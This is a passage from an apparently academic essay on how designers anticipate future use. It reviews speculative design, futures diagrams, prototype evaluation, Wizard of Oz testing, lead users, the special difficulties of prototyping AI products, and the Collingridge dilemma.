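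Existing studies also have the wrong participants or lack a proper comparison. Schoemaker asked MBA students about matters such as Olympic medals and did not assign them to groups at random. Philipp Meissner and Torsten Wulf, who ran the experiment on the wording of problems, did use random assignment, but their participants were also students and the exercises were unlike a company's own planning. Phadnis and colleagues studied real experts and real decisions but had no control group.

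Derbyshire and colleagues would like to see researchers test a scenario exercise experimentally with a company's own managers, then repeat the experiment in several other companies. They admit that it is hard to keep the participants and the control group separate, since managers who do the exercise will mention it to colleagues in the control group.

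## Speculative design and design fiction

Some designers imagine futures to start a discussion. They build an object from a world that does not exist, such as a ballot paper for choosing the only sofa that a country will make this year, and show it to people. They succeed if people think differently afterwards, which is hard to check. Planners write scenarios to help somebody decide, so a researcher can at least ask whether the decisions improved.

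### Three kinds of imagined object

Speculative design begins with a "what if" question. In *Speculative Everything* (2013), Anthony Dunne and Fiona Raby use objects and images to show how things could be, so that people can discuss which futures they want and which they don't. They rarely show how things should be, because they find that moralistic.

Critical design concerns the present. Dunne and Raby coined the term in the mid-1990s because they thought designers too readily assumed that technology was good and could solve any problem. Critical designers make objects that challenge assumptions behind everyday products. In their *Critical Design FAQ*, Dunne and Raby call it "more of an attitude than anything else" and contrast it with affirmative design, which reinforces the status quo.

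Design fiction adds a story. The science fiction writer Bruce Sterling used the term in a 2005 book, and the designer Julian Bleecker developed the idea in an essay that he introduced in Near Future Laboratory's *Design Fiction* (2009). In Slate's interview *Bruce Sterling on Design Fictions* (2012), Sterling defined design fiction as "the deliberate use of diegetic prototypes to suspend disbelief about change". A diegetic prototype belongs to the world of a story, like a gadget that a film character uses without remarking on it.

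*Expanding Modes of Reflection in Design Futuring* (Kozubaev, Elsden and colleagues, 2020) discusses an example that looks like a page from a programmers' help forum. A programmer asks about using a brain-computer interface to moderate abusive content and begins to have ethical doubts, but the technical questions crowd them out. The page has almost no plot, yet readers can work out a good deal about the world it comes from.

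A company that makes locks for apartment buildings could use speculative design, critical design and design fiction. A speculative designer might build the door of a block where residents vote on who may enter, and ask people whether they would live there. A critical designer might make a lock that prints a receipt for every visitor, so that people wonder why a front door should keep records. A design fiction might be a leaflet from 2040 that tells tenants what to do when their door fails to recognise their carer.

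One object can serve more than one of these aims, and scholars draw the boundaries differently. Malpass (2013), in *Between Wit and Reason*, sorts such work by the kind of satire the designer uses. Companies use the same techniques to reassure people. Blythe, in *Research Through Design Fiction* (2014), mentions films by Microsoft and Philips that imply the future is safe in the companies' hands. Blythe also observes that design scenarios, including Weiser's story of Sal, usually leave out conflict. A design fiction, by contrast, can include somebody who objects to the product.

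### The futures diagram

Dunne and Raby place their work on a diagram of cones that spread out from the present, adapted from one that the futurologist Stuart Candy showed at the Royal College of Art in 2009. The idea dates from 1990 or earlier, and Joseph Voros popularised it among futures researchers in the 2000s. The examples below apply it to the lock.

| Cone | Futures it contains | Example for a front door in 15 years |
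|---|---|---|
| Probable | What is likely to happen without an upheaval such as a war or financial crash | Most residents still carry phones |
| Plausible | What could happen, as explored in scenario planning | A tracking scandal makes many people give up their phones |
| Possible | Anything that science allows and that a believable chain of events could bring about | Residents agree to do without locks |
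| Preferable | What people want | Residents, landlords and couriers may disagree |

The first three cones fit inside one another, because anything probable is also plausible and anything plausible is also possible. The possible cone is very wide, since Dunne and Raby, following the physicist Michio Kaku, rule out only perpetual motion and seeing the future. They also want viewers to be able to imagine how today's world could lead to the one shown, even if every step is invented. Fantasy lies outside the diagram because it has so few links to the real world.

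Dunne and Raby say they have no interest in prediction, which they call "a pointless activity" because predictions about technology keep failing. The record of Kahn and Wiener's computing forecasts shows that this is too sweeping. Dunne and Raby's own diagram also depends on prediction, since anyone who puts a future in the probable cone is making a forecast.

Dunne and Raby ask who decides which futures are preferable, and answer that at present government and industry do. They draw the preferable cone across the probable and plausible ones, which seems to leave out futures that people would welcome but that nobody yet finds plausible. Speculative designers might be expected to care most about those futures.

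Kozubaev and colleagues object that the cones start from a single point, as if everyone shared one present. A tenant locked out by a faulty reader and a landlord who has saved money on keys would probably draw different cones. The left-to-right layout also reflects a Western picture of time. Speakers of Aymara, an Andean language, describe the future as behind them and gesture backwards when discussing it.

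The diagram is useful for sorting futures that somebody has already thought of. It does not help with unawareness, because designers cannot place a future on it that they have not imagined.

### A vote for the only sofa

*What Doesn't Have a Place in the Future?* (Lockton and Coops, 2026) describes three projects by master's students in industrial design at Eindhoven University of Technology. Designers usually add things to the future, so the brief asked students to imagine a museum in 2050 with a cabinet of objects and habits that had disappeared from everyday life. They then had to exhibit what they made as a probe, an object that draws out people's responses.

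Four of the students imagined a 2050 without ordinary shopping, in which climate change and scarce materials have led the Dutch government to control which new products companies may launch. Each month experts present a few products in one category, the public votes, and only the winner goes into production that year. The students also invented an opposition movement, Reclaim Rebellion, made up of large manufacturers, out-of-work designers and people who want freedom of choice.

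In June 2024, visitors to the exhibition received a voter registration card with the catalogue. On a screen, an AI-generated government spokesperson explained the rules and presented the candidates, including a sofa, a table and a storage bench, with an estimate of each one's environmental impact. Then the picture broke up, and the rebels urged voters to protest by choosing every product. Poll workers, one of whom was secretly a rebel, scanned each visitor's hand and issued a ballot paper. Visitors voted with the red pencils used in Dutch elections and put their ballots in a real ballot box lent by the city. After each vote, the poll workers stepped out of their roles and asked visitors why they had voted as they did.

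Twenty-seven visitors voted. Ten chose everything, and the sofa won with seven votes. Most visitors favoured more sustainable consumption, and many accepted government action to achieve it, but they often rejected limiting each category to one choice. They expected companies to sway the vote through lobbying and advertising, and worried about distorted prices and a loss of innovation. Some compared the system to shopping in the Soviet Union. Lockton and Coops conclude that the conflict between consuming less and keeping variety will matter to any real policy that restricts choice.

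### What the responses can show

That conclusion is believable, but the ten protest votes are weak evidence for it. The rebels had used the screen, posters and one of the poll workers to tell visitors how to protest. Some visitors may have joined in for fun, and none of them actually had to go without a sofa. The students could have tested the rebels' effect by leaving them out for half the visitors.

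The comments are more informative, especially where visitors raised problems that do not appear in the story, such as distorted prices. Casting a vote may have helped them see how the policy could go wrong. A short questionnaire might have produced the same comments, but the students did not try one.

The other two projects have similar weaknesses. One group imagined a world without coffee and invited visitors to mix a scent that recalled a coffee memory, using ground coffee with ingredients such as lavender or citrus peel. Fifteen people took part. Visitors generally said they would miss the breaks and the company more than the taste or the caffeine, so designers of a substitute might do better to preserve the break than to copy the flavour. But the students had also asked for people's fondest coffee memory, which invites answers about occasions.

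The third group displayed wedding objects from the future, including a veil for four people and six rings from a community marriage, and asked visitors to model their own in clay. The fifteen participants generally dropped the idea that a marriage joins two people. They attributed this partly to changing attitudes among the young. Design fixation could also explain the result, because they had just seen examples of group marriage. Only a comparison with visitors who had not seen the display could distinguish between these explanations.

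Lockton and Coops acknowledge that they had few visitors, who were mostly young and unrepresentative. Evaluation is also a problem beyond student projects. Blythe examined 100 abstracts of research in which designers learn by making things, and found that the word "evaluation" appeared only three times in almost 16,000 words. These researchers seldom state a hypothesis, and their results often resemble responses to art, in that some people like the object and others do not.

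Kozubaev and colleagues, who all practise this kind of design, agree that their field struggles to evaluate its work and rarely builds on earlier projects. They recommend that researchers name in advance the "anticipated phenomena" they want to study, meaning the future behaviour or experience that matters regardless of the gadget. For example, the sofa project could have named the phenomenon that people who want less consumption will still reject a rule that removes variety, and the students could then have looked for evidence against it.

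Longer contact with the fiction also helps. In the Hawkeye project, people in eight homes spent three weeks using a control panel to care for a fictional woman with dementia who lived in a smart home. Over that time they had to think about surveillance and privacy in particular situations, which is closer to a carer's experience than visiting an exhibition is.

Some speculative designers would say that they want to provoke debate and have no findings to defend, but they would still need to check whether their objects had provoked debate.

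### When people take a fiction for fact

A convincing design fiction looks real, so some people will believe it. Kozubaev and colleagues cite PeriodShare, a deliberately dystopian service for tracking menstruation, whose designers gave it a live page on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter and took it to trade shows. Sterling himself compared design fiction with deliberate deception in an interview with Shenoy (2018), and its title, *Fake news often reads or looks on video, like weaponized design fiction*, uses his phrase.

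Designers defend realism because people react more honestly to something that seems ordinary. Kozubaev and colleagues accept this but want designers to control where people encounter the work. The sofa vote did this well, since the poll workers dropped their roles as soon as each visitor had voted. A web page is harder to control because people can copy it without the explanation.

The usual defence also contains a mistake. Sterling, like Dunne and Raby, wants audiences to suspend their disbelief, and people can do that only if they know they are looking at a fiction. Someone who takes PeriodShare for a real company has no disbelief to suspend. A plain label would make the work somewhat less surprising, but audiences could still suspend their disbelief.

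Labels do not prevent every misunderstanding. BinCam, a working research prototype, used a phone in the lid of a rubbish bin to photograph the contents and post the pictures on Facebook for friends to judge. Blythe recalls that the *Daily Mail*, a British newspaper, presented it as an attempt by local government to set up a surveillance state. He replies that the researchers were producing knowledge, not a product, and that the outcry made BinCam more interesting. The outcry probably did, but that would not reassure readers who thought their council was about to install the device.

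### Who imagines the future

People who make speculative objects tend to have similar backgrounds. Mazé (2019), in *Politics of Designing Visions of the Future*, notes that critical designers often present their work in art museums and coffee-table books, and so seem to assume an audience from a particular social niche. These designers usually leave their own politics unstated. Kozubaev and colleagues, who all work at Western universities, concede that such work can be elitist and ask designers to state the position they are speaking from. This helps readers judge a project, but it doesn't change whose future they see. A better response is to let other people imagine the futures, and two reviews published in 2025 show how often this happens in computing research.

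Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (*Scenarios in Computing Research*, 2025) searched the digital library of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main publisher in computing, for papers from January 2015 to January 2025 that used scenarios to explore emerging technologies. They screened 555 records and kept 59 papers. The number of these papers rose from an average of two a year between 2015 and 2020 to 15 in 2024. Twenty-one of the 59 were mainly about AI, and all but one of those appeared in 2022 or later.

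The reviewers recorded who wrote the futures in each paper. They counted anyone with a professional background in the technology or its field of use as an expert. They also graded participants' power on four levels. At "consult", participants rank or comment on what they see. At "include", they can change futures that the researchers began, and at "collaborate" they help to create them. At "own", they lead the work and decide the outcome. Three papers involved only their authors, leaving 56 that involved other people.

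| Level | Papers | Experts wrote | Non-experts wrote | Both wrote | Language model wrote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consult | 21 | 19 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Include | 13 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Collaborate | 17 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 0 |
| Own | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Non-experts wrote the futures alone in 12 of the 59 papers and shared the writing in roughly another quarter. Barnett and colleagues add the papers in which non-experts judged futures written by experts, and report that non-experts played a crucial role in 64 percent of the papers. That is a generous count, because judging a future gives a person much less influence than writing one. The levels also overlap. At "include", the researchers are supposed to have created the futures, but non-experts wrote or helped to write them in eight of the 13 papers.

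Still, designers did not write everything, which weakens the objection about privilege. One of the five projects at the top level involved ovaHimba communities in Namibia and Angola, whose members walked through their surroundings together and discussed the technology they wanted. The main aim of twelve of the 59 papers was to help marginalised groups imagine technological futures.

Of the 59 papers, 33 called their method "speculative design", but only six of those aimed mainly to provoke ethical reflection. Eleven aimed to give marginalised groups a say, eight to gather people's needs and values, four to anticipate threats, and four to explore reactions to new devices. Much of this work resembles ordinary user research with an imaginary product.

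In *Let's Talk Futures*, Sanchez, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked more broadly how research on human-computer interaction treats the future. They searched 11 ACM conferences and periodicals from 2008 to 2023 and found 11,587 papers with suitable keywords. To focus on influential work, they kept the 2,621 papers that had at least 50 citations or were among the most cited 15 percent of their year. Four researchers then checked the introductions, discussions and conclusions of these papers.

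Sanchez and colleagues excluded 2,157 papers that did not really discuss the future. Another 259 mentioned it only in passing, often in a sentence about how popular the device they presented would become. The makers of one gadget hoped that "anyone would carry and use" it every day. Only 205 papers, about 8 percent, described a future at any length, and the researchers read these in full.

Many of the 205 papers explored uncertainty or questioned whose interests a design served, and such work has become more common. But technology usually remained the starting point, and Western assumptions dominated. Very few papers looked far ahead in any detail. The papers often mentioned "the long term" without specifying whether that meant five years or fifty. Even those that used design fiction or speculative design often extrapolated linearly from today's technology and habits.

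The reviewers do not give counts for most of these patterns, so it is hard to say how strong each one is. Their citation threshold may also have excluded unconventional work with few citations. Barnett and colleagues used a lower threshold and found many participatory projects, though they were also looking specifically for scenarios. Neither team measured whether a project changed what anyone thought or built.

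### Reaching the people who decide

Even an excellent speculative design may never reach engineers, managers or officials. Sanchez and colleagues cite interviews and other research suggesting why computer scientists seldom use these methods. Few have training in imagining unintended consequences, and they tend to regard design fiction as something for designers. They also have to publish quickly, and funders reward work that looks feasible.

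Mazé describes a designed vision that did reach people in power. In 1931 a group of Swedish modernists published *acceptera*, a manifesto that used text, pictures and proposed designs to contrast a standardised industrial society with a backward, divided one. The publishing arm of the Social Democratic party distributed the manifesto, which had a lasting influence on the Swedish welfare state. However, the group was arguing for one future and had a political party's support. The case shows that designed images can persuade, but it provides little evidence about whether open-ended provocation affects policy.

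Smaller audiences may be a more realistic target. In one study in Barnett and colleagues' review, people who work on AI used scenarios to find harms in a system before it caused them, and they could act on what they found. One participant said that clients hated how abstract the usual ethics tools were and would love something this specific. A speculative lock would similarly have more effect at a lock company's design meeting than in a gallery, although the public would have no part in the discussion. Barnett and colleagues think researchers could do much more to apply scenarios to regulation and policy.

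### New futures or familiar fiction

Sterling has doubts about his own profession's imagination. In Icon's *Conversation Dunne Raby and Bruce Sterling*, he lists the stock objects of science fiction, such as ray guns, time machines and robots, and calls them a very small part of what people could imagine. In *Futures a short interview with Bruce Sterling*, a 2014 interview with Nova, he describes science fiction writers inventing something far-fetched or satirical and then finding it already on sale at Walmart.

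Other evidence suggests that speculation mostly rearranges familiar things, as expected from structured imagination. The sofa vote combined an election, rationing and a rebel movement, and visitors recognised the Soviet Union in it. Changing who imagines the future does not remove this limit. Sanchez and colleagues quote a study by Christina Harrington and Tawanna Dillahunt in which young Black adults designed technological futures. Every future contained some form of racism, and the participants found it hard to imagine technology in a world without it. Readers can learn a great deal about the present from these futures, and designers who had never experienced racism might well have left it out.

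The best argument for these methods is probably that they can add to the possibilities a designer considers, because a possibility can be old and still be new to the person designing a particular product. People in Eindhoven knew about elections and shortages, but probably few furniture designers had asked how these would work if the public chose one sofa a year.

How much speculative design adds seems to depend on the starting point. Asking people what will disappear gives them a different place to begin, which a plain request for originality does not. Lockton and Coops had not seen a design project about losing coffee before, and the students found the idea by thinking about objects from their own childhoods. Nobody has compared this brief with an ordinary one, so its benefit is a reasonable guess.

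A design team could check with little effort whether such a discussion adds anything. Before showing people the leaflet from 2040, the lock company's designers would list every use and harm they could think of. Afterwards they would note which uses and harms the discussion had added, and six months later they would record whether any of these had changed the lock.

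## Learning about future use from prototypes and early users

A fictional leaflet from 2040 can get tenants talking about a lock that recognises their carer, but it cannot show what they would do if the lock failed while they were carrying shopping. To find that out, designers build a prototype, an early version that works at least in part, and watch people use it. This gives them evidence of behaviour as well as opinion, but only of present behaviour.

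Salovaara, Oulasvirta and Jacucci (2017), in *Evaluation of Prototypes and the Problem of Possible Futures*, describe a present–future gap between the conditions in which researchers test a prototype and those in which people will use the product. They think their field, human–computer interaction, overlooked the gap because it borrowed its methods from disciplines such as psychology and anthropology, which seldom study objects still being designed.

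### A device that could only take notes

One example is Classroom 2000, a 1990s project in which university students tried a note-taking application on tablet-like devices. Students did not yet use laptops or phones in class, so the trial created conditions that became ordinary in the 2010s. It found some benefits that later experience confirmed, such as helping students who did not normally take notes.

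The trial did not reveal the problem of distraction. Salovaara and colleagues regard distraction, along with students who stop taking notes because the material is online, as the main puzzle that networked computers pose for teachers today. The trial devices had only one purpose, so a bored student could look out of the window but could not use the device to message a friend or watch a film. More students or another year of lectures would not have revealed this kind of distraction, because the devices lacked the applications that cause it.

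Salovaara and colleagues suggest that an early warning might have left schools and universities with fewer such problems, which seems optimistic. Students bought phones for reasons unrelated to lectures and brought them along, so a forewarned university would still have had to decide what to do about them.

A prototype study has three stages in their account. In envisioning, a team imagines a future product and its use. In concretisation, the team makes part of that vision real today by choosing a device, participants, a place and tasks. In projection, it interprets what it observed to decide what the findings imply about future use. (Projection here means interpretation, not the extension of a measured trend.)

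Classroom 2000 represented a future full of computers with a device that had one function. This gap between the prototype and the imagined future would mislead people only if they concluded from the trial that computers in general help students in lectures. The trial supported a narrower conclusion about digital notes.

### Control and staging

Evaluators can reduce the gap through control, which restricts features of the present that the intended future will probably lack, and staging, which adds features that the future will have but the present lacks. In a test of fully digital note-taking, evaluators could remove pens and paper from the room (control) and supply a stylus that works well (staging).

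| Technique | Type | Example | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping conditions alike | Control | Testing outdoor phone maps only in cloudy weather, so that every screen is equally readable | The finding may not hold in sunshine |
| Blocking familiar tools | Control | Asking people not to use their usual messaging apps | People behave unnaturally |
| Making the test a game | Mainly control | Having teams compete in a trial of a map app | People act as players, not as ordinary users |
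| Supplying props | Staging | Mock content, or actors who play other people | High cost, or a convincing version of the wrong future |
| Choosing an intense setting | Staging | Testing group messaging at a big sports event, where friends keep getting separated | The finding may apply only to such events |
| Recruiting unusual people | Staging | Asking skilled video game players to test 3D maps | They may differ from future users in other ways |

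Each technique has a drawback. The study with the game players compared flat and 3D maps on a phone. The researchers recruited players of *Counter-Strike*, a shooting game, because most people use 3D maps badly, which would have made the comparison unfair. They also stopped participants from switching to other apps and set the tasks in a fixed order. These choices made the comparison fair, but the results apply to people in a hurry, not to people wandering around a city. The players may also have been more competitive than average.

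Salovaara and colleagues consider control safest when it blocks features that the future will lack or that have no bearing on the research question. Classroom 2000 shows the risk of blocking other features. Its single-purpose devices prevented students from using other applications as firmly as an instruction would have, but students in the 2010s had those applications.

### Stating how far the future may differ

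Researchers usually ask whether a finding applies to other people and places. Salovaara and colleagues add projective validity, which a study has if its conclusions hold in the relevant future. Often nobody can check this until that future arrives, and it may never arrive. An evaluator can still state a "margin of tolerance", which is how far the actual future could differ from the staged one before the conclusions fail.

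To define the margin, the evaluator chooses a time period, lists and specifies the features to stage or control, and lists the present-day features that should stay the same. Salovaara and colleagues give the example of a digital note-taking system five years in the future. Its tablet has a screen of at least 150 dots per inch, a stylus delay of 5 milliseconds and 97 percent accuracy in reading handwriting, and users can share notes without effort. The evaluator removes pens and scrap paper, and assumes that batteries will still limit what the device can do. If participants then share other people's copyrighted material with their own annotations, the team learns that the product will need rules for this kind of sharing.

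This list is far more precise than most descriptions of future use, but like the fault trees for the car, it leaves things out. It mentions neither messages nor games, so a team could meet the whole specification and still fail to anticipate distraction, as Classroom 2000 did. Because the list is written down, a colleague can read it and ask what else will be on the tablet.

Salovaara and colleagues recommend five practices. Evaluators should aim to understand the prototype in a plausible future, judge each choice of method by the future it creates, and publish their assumptions about that future. When they repeat a study, they should vary the conditions to find out how wide the margin is. After a product launches, they should compare how people use it with what the tests implied, so that they can design better tests. Companies often monitor their products already, but rarely to improve their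 tests.

The last practice seems the most valuable because it is the only one that produces evidence about projective validity. Salovaara and colleagues argue for the other four, which are sensible, but do not test them. They also concede that their advice suits stand-alone products. A team cannot realistically test a new way to pay in an online shop without a catalogue and deliveries, which tie the test to the present. For the distant future the margin may disappear, and a trial can then show only that the product would be useful in at least one possible future.

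### A person behind the machine

Designers can test a machine before anyone knows how to build it if a hidden person does the machine's work. This is called the Wizard of Oz method, named after the wizard in the story who turns out to be a man behind a curtain. *Pulling Back the Curtain on the Wizards of Oz* (Porcheron, Fischer and Reeves, 2020) describes it as a widespread practice, particularly for systems that involve automation or artificial intelligence.

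In *Wizard of Oz (WoZ)*, Kelley recalls using the Wizard of Oz method to develop a program that understood typed English, which he described in a 1984 paper. In the early phases, people typed requests and a hidden experimenter interpreted them in place of the program. This let Kelley collect the words people chose when they believed that a computer would understand them. He then built a simple program that, by his account, recognised far more of what people typed than much more complex systems did.

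If the lock company wanted a door that talks to visitors, it could first have an employee in the next room answer through a loudspeaker. In one afternoon it might learn that couriers interrupt the greeting, or that nobody wants to explain their visit in front of neighbours. According to *Has Wizard of Oz Testing Passed*, designers of AI products value this method because it is cheap and quick, and lets them try one experience without building everything around it.

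Wizard of Oz studies, in which a hidden operator simulates the system, are hard to run well. *Wizard of Oz Experimentation for Language Technology Applications* (2024) reports interviews with researchers who had run them. Their operators replied late, had too much to attend to, or had received no training. Seven interviewees said it was difficult to hide the operator, and operators who responded inconsistently could confuse participants. Two said that a study should include deliberate mistakes so that designers can see how people recover from them. One remedy was to give the operator a single well-defined task and let software add the delays and errors.

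### Users ahead of the market

In 1986 Eric von Hippel, who studies innovation at MIT, advised companies developing very new kinds of products to study "lead users" rather than ordinary customers, who give poor answers because they have no experience of such products and think in terms of ones they know. Lead users already have a strong need that the rest of the market will have months or years later, and they expect to gain a lot from meeting it. Many have already built something for themselves.

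Lead users reduce the need to stage future conditions because they already live with some of them. Salovaara and colleagues mention divers, downhill skiers and skateboarders, whom a camera maker might recruit because they were early to film themselves. To use this method, someone must forecast which minorities are ahead of a trend and which are merely unusual. A suitable minority must also exist. In the 1990s, a lead user for studying distraction in lectures would have been someone who already sat through long meetings with a networked computer, and few people did.

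The best-known evidence comes from 3M. In 2002 Gary Lilien, von Hippel and three colleagues compared five product ideas that 3M had developed with lead users and 42 that it had developed in its usual ways. The lead user ideas were forecast to reach average annual sales of $146 million after five years, compared with $18 million for the others.

These figures were sales forecasts. In *Reviewing the Usefulness of Lead User Method*, Yamashiro and Akimoto (2016) object that such forecasts are too subjective and personal to be reliable evidence for the conclusion. People who have just finished an exciting project are likely to be optimistic about its prospects, and sales are hardest to predict for novel products, which the lead user method is meant to produce. Yamashiro and Akimoto also doubt that the lead user process differs in kind from the methods it was compared with. In any case, five projects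 are too few to establish much.

Muji, a Japanese consumer goods brand, developed some products from customers' ideas and others from its designers' ideas over the same period. In their first year, the customers' products brought in three times the revenue of the designers' products. According to the Rotterdam School of Management, the revenue ratio after three years was five to one, and the customers' products had six times the gross margin and were much more likely to survive the three-year trial period.

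This is better evidence for a different claim, because Muji drew on its customers in general rather than on people ahead of the market. A company that invites ideas from the public can also pick the best of many, so the result may owe as much to selection as to the customers' insight. The products sold within three years to people much like those who suggested them, so the gap between present and future use was small.

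### Why AI products are harder to prototype

All these methods are harder to use for products that contain AI. In *Re-examining Whether, Why, and How Human-AI Interaction Is Uniquely Difficult to Design*, Yang, Steinfeld and colleagues (2020) reviewed their own design projects, studies of practitioners and teaching. They traced the difficulties to uncertainty about what an AI system can do and how well, and to the complexity of what it may produce.

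Uncertainty is greatest when a team is looking for ideas, which is also when its choices matter most, and it falls once the team has a working system. Complex output is hard to design for because designers usually draw what a user will see. They can draw both results of a face detector, "face" and "no face", but not every reply that an automatic email writer might suggest.

Yang and colleagues sorted systems into four levels. At level 1, a system learns from a fixed set of data and has a few possible outputs, as a face detector does. At level 4, a system keeps learning after release and its outputs are open-ended, as with search engines and news feeds. Simulators that follow fixed rules work only for levels 1 and 2. Yang's dissertation, *Profiling Artificial Intelligence as a Material for User Experience Design* (2020), concludes that existing design methods work best at level 1 and worst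 at level 4. For example, a trial with 20 people cannot show what a news feed will be like after it has learned from millions of users for a year.

This account describes the situation before chatbots became common. In 2020 a designer with an idea usually needed engineers and data to get a model to try. Today a designer can describe a task to a general-purpose model and see what it does within a minute. This has reduced the first difficulty, at least for current models and the examples the designer thinks to try. The second has grown, because these models can produce almost any text.

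Using a hidden human operator assumes away the first difficulty and represents the second badly. *Wizard of Errors* (2023) points out that machine learning errors differ from human errors and are hard for people to reproduce. It cites a 2012 review by Riek, in which only 3.7 percent of Wizard of Oz studies with robots included deliberate errors. In the lock company's test, the employee might mishear a name. A language model might hear the name correctly but immediately assure the courier that the resident had left instructions that do not exist. Tenants who had tried only the version with the employee would trust the door too much.

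Adding errors at random does not solve this. Consider the imagined tablet that reads handwriting with 97 percent accuracy. An operator could simulate it by getting three words in every hundred wrong for everybody. But a real recogniser might read 94 percent of people perfectly and get half the words wrong for the other 6 percent, whose handwriting differs from its training examples. Its average accuracy is the same:

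0.94 × 100% + 0.06 × 50% = 97%

If errors are spread evenly across users, everyone puts up with a few corrections. If they are concentrated on one person in 17, that person cannot use the product at all, and designers would never discover this from a trial with simulated errors.

Instead of having a person simulate the system, designers can use a real model from the start. *fAIlureNotes* (2023) presents a tool with which designers repeatedly probe a computer vision model, find the cases it gets wrong and design for them. These are real machine errors, unlike those of a person simulating the system, but the model in the finished product may make different ones.

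### Eighteen designers and an AI product three years away

Two studies published in 2026 looked at how designers cope at the stage where, according to Yang and colleagues, uncertainty is greatest. For the first, *How Designers Envision Value-Oriented AI Design Concepts with Generative AI*, Sinlapanuntakul, Dangol and colleagues asked 18 interaction designers to imagine the world three years ahead and invent an AI product to help designers. The participants had 2 to 24 years of experience, but only four had designed AI products professionally.

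Each designer chose one of ten values, such as privacy, creativity or efficiency, to build the idea around. They then had 20 minutes to make a sketch while thinking aloud, using whichever AI tools they knew, such as ChatGPT or Midjourney. A 45-minute interview followed.

Most of the 18 designers chose efficiency as their value, and many of their sketches showed similar products that automated a workflow or ranked tasks. Sixteen had trouble turning their value into concrete features. Thirteen accepted the AI's suggestions too early, because they sounded technically expert and seemed to fit the chosen value. One of them later realised that the AI had given a false sense of having explored the possibilities thoroughly. Designers who made themselves pause before accepting a suggestion found more problems and marked more limitations on their sketches.

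The designers could notice problems more easily than they could describe a better design. One felt that the AI's suggestions would only appear to give users a choice, but could not explain why. The designers also missed some problems. A product meant to protect designers' autonomy automatically checked their work against company standards, and the sketch showed no way to overrule it.

Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues think the popularity of efficiency shows that AI tools had already narrowed what designers imagine. The evidence is weak, because participants picked their values before consulting any AI in the session, and one explained the choice by tight deadlines at work, which designers faced long before AI. No group worked without AI, so we can't tell from the study whether the tools made the ideas more alike. The experiments on design fixation are better evidence for that. The participants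 were also designing for people like themselves, which made the task easier.

### Cards for values and harms

The second study, *Developing an AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit* (Sinlapanuntakul, Moon and colleagues, 2026), describes a set of materials built for the same early stage. A library explains eight things AI can do, such as detecting, forecasting and generating, with two examples of each. A set of 24 cards covers values and the harms that threaten them. Designers can also put two of these values on the axes of a chart, called a "tension map", and place their ideas between them.

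Thirty designers watched videos of the first version and rated it 6.47 out of 7 for usefulness but 5.57 for how likely they were to adopt it. Twenty-six were reluctant to leave their usual software for a separate website, so the researchers moved the materials into an online whiteboard that many designers already use. They also removed the sliders for scoring each value, which 21 designers had questioned, including one who asked how a 5 on trust differed from a 6.

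Twelve other designers then used the new version in sessions of about 90 minutes. Each worked on a brief from outside their own industry, either to support students' well-being or to help city residents feel they belong. One designer had sketched an AI that detects stress and suggests a break. After putting the card for autonomy next to another card, the designer saw that the feature took a choice away from the student, and restructured the whole idea. Another had given every resident a personalised neighbourhood feed. This designer then wondered whether people who each see a different neighbourhood are living together, and added a feed that everyone shares.

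Designers who turned to the harm cards in the first ten minutes changed the core of their idea 3.26 times on average, compared with 1.84 for those who turned to them later. This fits the other observations, but it is weak evidence that the cards caused the changes. Nobody assigned the designers to see the harms early or late, and someone who turns to harms first may be more willing to revise anyway. With 12 people split into two groups, whole-number counts can't average 3.26 or 1.84, so the researchers must have calculated these figures in some other way.

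More changes do not necessarily make a better product. Nobody built these ideas, so nobody knows whether the harms the designers removed would have occurred. The cards probably work as naming a branch of a fault tree does, by bringing to mind harms that designers would recognise but not think of on their own. They can do this only for the harms they list.

### When the model improves during the project

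Neither study addressed what AI would be able to do in three years, though the task in the first was set that far ahead. This matters for real projects because a product that takes 18 months to develop will probably launch with a better model than the one its makers tested, and forecasters have tended to underestimate how much models improve.

Yang and colleagues observed that uncertainty falls once a working system exists, but this holds only until the next model. Some ideas that failed in testing will begin to work, and some features will become unnecessary, such as a screen that asks the user to correct mistakes the new model no longer makes. Findings about people may also stop being true, because users adjust their behaviour to how often a system fails.

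Suppose the talking door misjudges one visitor in 20 during the trial, and ten people visit each day. It makes a mistake every two days on average, so the resident checks its decisions and catches nine mistakes in ten. One mistake gets through every 20 days. By launch, a better model misjudges only one visitor in 500, but the resident has stopped checking, so a mistake gets through every 50 days. The model is 25 times more accurate, yet mistakes get through only two and a half times less often. The trial measured the model's accuracy and the resident's vigilance correctly, but by launch the model had improved and the resident's work had changed with it, as the air traffic controllers' work changed with their tools.

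A team can prepare for this by testing a range of models. The present model makes real machine errors. To imitate a better model, a hidden person can correct some of its answers before the user sees them and leave the other errors in place. A company that plans to put a small, cheap model in its door could also test a large, expensive one today, on the assumption that small models will catch up. The assumption might be wrong, but a large model's mistakes are probably closer to those of a future small model than a human operator's are. Comparing how people behave with the weaker and stronger versions gives some idea of how wide the margin of tolerance is.

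It also helps to save the conversations in which the door made mistakes, along with the ideas the team rejected because no model could carry them out. The team can then test each new model on all of them in an afternoon. Repeating the trial with tenants takes longer, but the saved conversations can't show whether tenants are still checking the door.

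## Designing so that less has to be foreseen

A lock company that repeats its trials with each new AI model will keep learning how tenants behave, but it can use what it learns only while it can still change the door. David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new and easy to change, people do not know enough about its harmful consequences to justify interfering, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". Researchers now call this the Collingridge dilemma.

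Designers use forecasts, scenarios and prototypes to try to learn earlier what they need to know. They can also address the other half of the dilemma by keeping a product easy to change, so that they need to know less at the start.

### Keeping mistakes cheap

*Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) argues that scholars cite the dilemma far more often than they discuss Collingridge's answers to it. Collingridge took from Karl Popper the view that people cannot avoid error, and concluded that they should prefer technologies whose errors they can find quickly and correct at little expense. If nobody can tell in advance what a correction would cost, he advised choosing the option with low fixed costs, because a wrong choice then wastes less money. He treated long construction times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure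 as warning signs, and found them in nuclear power, prefabricated tower blocks and the American space shuttle.

Planners can see these signs before anyone knows what harm a technology will do, which makes the dilemma less severe. In 1955 planners could see that a reactor would take years to build and would have little other use, even though nobody could have listed all the problems of nuclear power.

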